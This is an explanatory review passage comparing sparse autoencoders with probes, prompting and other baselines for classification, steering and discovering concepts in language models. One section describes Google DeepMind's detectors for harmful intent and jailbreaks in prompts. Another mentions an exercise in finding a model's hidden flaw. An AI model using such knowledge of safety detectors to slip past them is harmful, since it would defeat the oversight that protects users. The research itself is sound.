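Ranking SAEs against each other cannot show whether any of them is worth using, so researchers also compare them with simpler methods. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 yes/no classification tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on a front page or whether a name belongs to a basketball player. The standard approach is to fit a probe, such as logistic regression, to the activation at the last token. Their SAE version, a form of sparse probing, uses only the 16 or 128 latents whose average values differ most between the two classes. Limiting the probe to a few meaningful latents might stop it from learning accidental patterns, especially when the data is scarce or unreliable.

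To make the comparison fair, they used validation data to pick the best of five ordinary methods for each task, including logistic regression, nearest neighbours and small neural networks. They then added SAE classifiers to the options and checked whether the results on separate test data improved. On Gemma-2-9B, with plenty of balanced data, they picked an SAE classifier for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test result got slightly worse.

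The SAE classifiers did not help in harder conditions either. Kantamneni and colleagues tried as few as two training examples, classes that made up only 5% of the data, and training sets with up to half the labels wrong. They also tested eight tasks on text that differed systematically from the training text, where logistic regression generally did better. One latent was labelled "mentions of living rooms", with no language specified. It distinguished English prompts that mention a living room from those that don't with an area under the ROC curve of 0.99. This fell to 0.64 after the team translated the prompts into French, because the latent doesn't fire on the French phrase.

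*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about Kantamneni and colleagues' project, reports that promising results for SAEs repeatedly vanished as the baselines got stronger. For example, researchers at Anthropic had earlier reported a small advantage for SAE classifiers that use each latent's highest value across all tokens. When Kantamneni and colleagues used this method, the share of datasets on which the SAE classifier won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%, but the competing classifiers still saw only the last token. The share fell to 8.7% once the team added a baseline that learns which tokens to attend to. Lamsiyah and colleagues note that another favourable study of SAE classifiers compared them only with last-token baselines, though other differences between the studies may matter too.

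Kantamneni and colleagues also used a latent to find labelling errors in a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. The latent fires on ungrammatical text. It also fired on some sentences labelled grammatical, and many of these contained mistakes. Three language models voted on 1,000 of the sentences, and the result differed from the original label for 25% of them. The latent was more accurate than logistic regression on those mislabelled sentences, but the two had about the same accuracy overall, so the latent must have done worse on the correctly labelled ones. Logistic regression could also find the labelling errors.

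The usual objectives poorly predicted which SAEs made good classifiers. SAEs with higher L0 did better, which fits Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's finding that many public SAEs are too sparse. Width made little difference. The team also compared eight SAE designs on Gemma-2-2B, from the original ReLU version to Matryoshka. Newer designs seemed slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant. Those designs had improved reconstruction at a given sparsity, so *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* warns that reconstruction may be a poor proxy for usefulness.

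### Steering against simpler methods

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tested both detection and steering on two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. They took 500 concepts per layer from the labels of public SAEs and had a language model write texts with and without each concept. For steering, they used the same kind of score from 0 to 2 as the study of 90 SAEs, which adopted it from them. These are the averages for some of the methods:

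| Method | Detection (area under ROC curve) | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen using examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Prompting means asking the model to include the concept, or asking another model whether the concept is present. LoRA trains a small set of added weights on texts that contain the concept. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, learns one direction for both detecting the concept and steering the model. Difference in means uses as its direction the average activation on texts with the concept minus the average on texts without it.

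Wrong labels explain much of the SAE's poor detection score. When Wu and colleagues ignored the labels and used training examples to find the latent that best detected each concept, the score rose from 0.695 to 0.917. That is still only about as good as a classifier that just counts words, which scored 0.914. A direction that detects a concept also doesn't necessarily make the model write about it. The latents chosen for detection steered no better than those chosen by label. The linear probe is a clearer example, since it was among the best detectors but steered worse than the SAE.

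Prompting is arguably an unfair comparison, because these models were trained to follow instructions. The comparison still matters to anyone who only wants a model to mention a particular concept, such as baseball. Difference in means is a better test of what the SAE has learned, because it also steers by adding one direction. It beat the SAE in all four layers, but unlike the SAE, it needs labelled examples of each concept.

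Better selection of latents has since narrowed the gap. In the study of 90 SAEs, the latents with the largest effects on confidence scored 0.289 in layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B. For the same layer, Wu and colleagues reported scores of 0.322 for difference in means and 1.075 for prompting, though on different concepts.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, get closer by labelling latents with human-made data. They use posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where people tag their questions with topics such as "baseball". A latent predicts a tag if it fires on more than a certain share of a post's tokens, and an adjusted F1 score measures how well its predictions match the real tags. They drop rare tags, as well as latents that have little effect on the output, then keep the 50 best matches. Steering with these latents came close to the LoRA score in *AxBench* but scored lower than prompting.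 It worked with both sparse and dense SAEs.

This is good evidence that SAEs contain some latents that steer well and that automatic labels often fail to identify them. But Jørgensen and Hansen tested only the 50 concepts that best matched the SAE's latents, whereas Wu and colleagues chose their concepts beforehand. A concept that someone needs to steer may not be among those 50. Jørgensen and Hansen's method also relies on people's tags, so it loses part of the advantage SAEs have in not needing labelled data.

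Lamsiyah and colleagues cite a benchmark for a different steering task, making a model answer in a chosen language. Difference in means scored 84.5 when applied to activations and 42.3 when applied to SAE latents. The two versions used different layers, so the SAE may not account for the whole gap.

Even successful steering doesn't prove that the network normally uses the direction. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe how an edit can work through a route that the network otherwise never uses. For example, an activation might have two numbers. The first is 1 for Mary and −1 for John, but no later layer reads it. The second is always 0, but later layers would respond if it changed. Changing the component of John's activation, (−1, 0), along the direction (1, 1)/√2 to match Mary's gives (0, 1). The second number has changed, so the output changes, even though neither number helped the network tell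 the names apart.

### Google DeepMind's negative results

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, announced that they were giving basic SAE research a lower priority. They had built detectors for harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts with jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's safety training. They then tested how well the detectors generalised to jailbreaks that were not in the training data. Detectors built on SAE latents did worse than ordinary linear probes, which performed very well and needed little compute.

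These results are not fully independent of Kantamneni and colleagues' study, because Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both. In an online discussion of the post, Nanda said this experiment was only one of his reasons. He also cited SAEs' failures on several other tasks, problems such as absorption and low sensitivity, and successes that seemed niche or contrived.

Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, objected that such experiments test whether a classifier generalises better when it can use only a few sensible concepts, not whether an SAE has found the right concepts. He expects that even a perfect SAE might not produce classifiers that generalise much better than ordinary probes. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge the same possibility. Nanda replied that a small gap would not have worried him, but a large one suggests that the SAE missed the concept or that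 the network has no single concept of harmful intent.

Another participant argued that the network's concept of harm might differ slightly from the dataset's. A probe trained on the dataset learns the dataset's concept, while an accurate SAE would learn the network's. The SAE would then score worse than the probe because it describes the network correctly. The participant suggested predicting the network's own behaviour instead, such as whether it will refuse a request. That seems a fairer test of an SAE as an explanation, though someone building a safety filter would still want the detector that finds the most harmful prompts.

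### Dictionaries built with supervision

Researchers can also compare an SAE with a dictionary that people build for a task they already understand, instead of with a classifier. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024) does this for sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", which GPT-2 small correctly continues with "Mary". Earlier research had worked out which parts of the network are involved in this task.

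They describe each sentence by three attributes: the name that appears once, the name that appears twice, and which of them comes first. Every value of each attribute gets its own direction. The dictionary then approximates an activation as a fixed average plus one direction for each attribute, here "Mary appears once", "John appears twice" and "the single name comes first". After checking that this dictionary works well, Makelov and colleagues put it and several SAEs through three tests:

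- **Reconstruction.** They replace activations with reconstructions and measure how strongly the model still prefers "Mary" to "John". They also remove the reconstruction, leaving its average and the error, to see whether the preference disappears.
- **Control.** To make the network treat Mary as, say, Anna, they compare the activations for the two sentences, remove a few latents found in the first and add a few from the second. A good dictionary needs few changes to have the same effect as swapping in the whole activation.
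- **Interpretation.** They check whether the sentences on which a latent fires match a simple property, such as "Mary appears once", using the F1 score.

The SAEs had interpretable latents but controlled the model less well than the supervised dictionary did. SAEs trained only on sentences of this kind needed fewer changes than those trained on general web text. Comparing an SAE with the supervised dictionary shows how far it falls short of what is possible with the same activations, which a fidelity score alone does not show.

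It also showed that when two attributes mattered to the task, the SAEs tended to learn only the one with the larger magnitude, even if the difference was slight. Squared error encourages this, because leaving out the smaller of two equally common features adds less error, even if the network relies more on the smaller one. The SAEs also split binary attributes into many latents with no clear meaning.

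Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that their tests could miss a useful dictionary that divides the task differently. To reduce this risk, they run the control test without regard to what the latents mean and let it pick different latents for each sentence, but people must still use their judgement to choose which attributes to edit. The interpretation test also needs judgement, because the property "this latent fires" would always get a perfect F1 score. Researchers must therefore use only simple properties, and Makelov and colleagues note that simplicity is hard to define formally.

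With supervised dictionaries, researchers carefully analyze one task instead of rating thousands of latents, which may be a good trade. But they can build these dictionaries only where they already know roughly what the network represents, and an SAE that does well on names might do badly on everything else.

### Finding concepts that nobody specified

Detection, steering and supervised dictionaries all start with a concept that someone has chosen. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva et al., 2026) argues that this explains the negative results. A person who can name a concept can collect examples and train a probe, or write a prompt. An SAE is at a disadvantage on these tasks because its latents can't contain more information than the activations they are computed from. But a probe for sarcasm won't reveal that surprise was the better concept to look for,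 whereas an SAE produces a long list of candidate concepts without anyone specifying them in advance.

A 2025 study by Rajiv Movva and others used SAEs to look for what makes texts successful or partisan. For news headlines, they trained an SAE on numerical representations of the headlines, selected the latents that best predicted how many readers engaged with a headline, and had a language model label them. Each label became a hypothesis, such as that headlines about a certain topic attract more readers. This method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than topic models, common phrases or asking a language model directly, and human raters found its hypotheses more helpful. The comparison with other methods makes this stronger evidence than a list of interesting latents, though Movva also co-wrote the paper that cites the study in support of SAEs.

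In another example, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used a method closely related to SAEs to study how a model writes rhyming couplets. When the first line ended in "grab it", they found that features for words that rhyme with "it" and for "rabbit" were active before the model began the second line. The second line ended in "rabbit", which suggests that the model had planned the rhyme, and interventions on the features supported this. Few people would have thought to train a probe for "rabbit" at that point in the text.

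Unreliable latents do less harm in this kind of work. A latent that fires on only half the headlines that fit its label is a poor detector but can still suggest a hypothesis. A researcher can then check every headline for the concept and discard the hypothesis if the pattern doesn't hold. The concept still needs to be precise, though. Lindsey and colleagues could not have identified the planned rhyme from a latent that fires on all animals.

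The case for SAEs is weaker where other methods can also make discoveries. Kantamneni and colleagues noticed through an SAE latent that the AI-written texts in one dataset usually ended with a full stop, while the human texts more often ended with a space. They later found the same flaw by running an ordinary classifier on other text and seeing that it responded most to punctuation. Marks reports that searching the training data by meaning was also a strong baseline in an exercise where teams had to find a model's hidden flaw. Another researcher in the same discussion doubts that SAEs are better at generating hypotheses than methods that need neither access to a model's internals nor a trained dictionary.

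Marks sees more promise in cases where people know the concept but lack the data to isolate it. In SAEBench's spurious correlation test, for example, each profession in the classifier's training data appears with only one gender, so no probe can learn from these examples alone which information is about gender and which is about the job. But a person can read the latents' labels and remove the latents about gender. Marks and others did this successfully, but deleting gendered words from the text later proved to work well too, so he considers the task easier than it first seemed.

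Searching for hypotheses requires specific, accurate labels, but not latents that fire on every relevant text, so label scores might predict success better for this task than for steering. The studies that Peng and colleagues cite compare SAEs with other methods, so they don't establish whether an SAE with a higher label score, better fidelity or a shorter description length leads to more discoveries.
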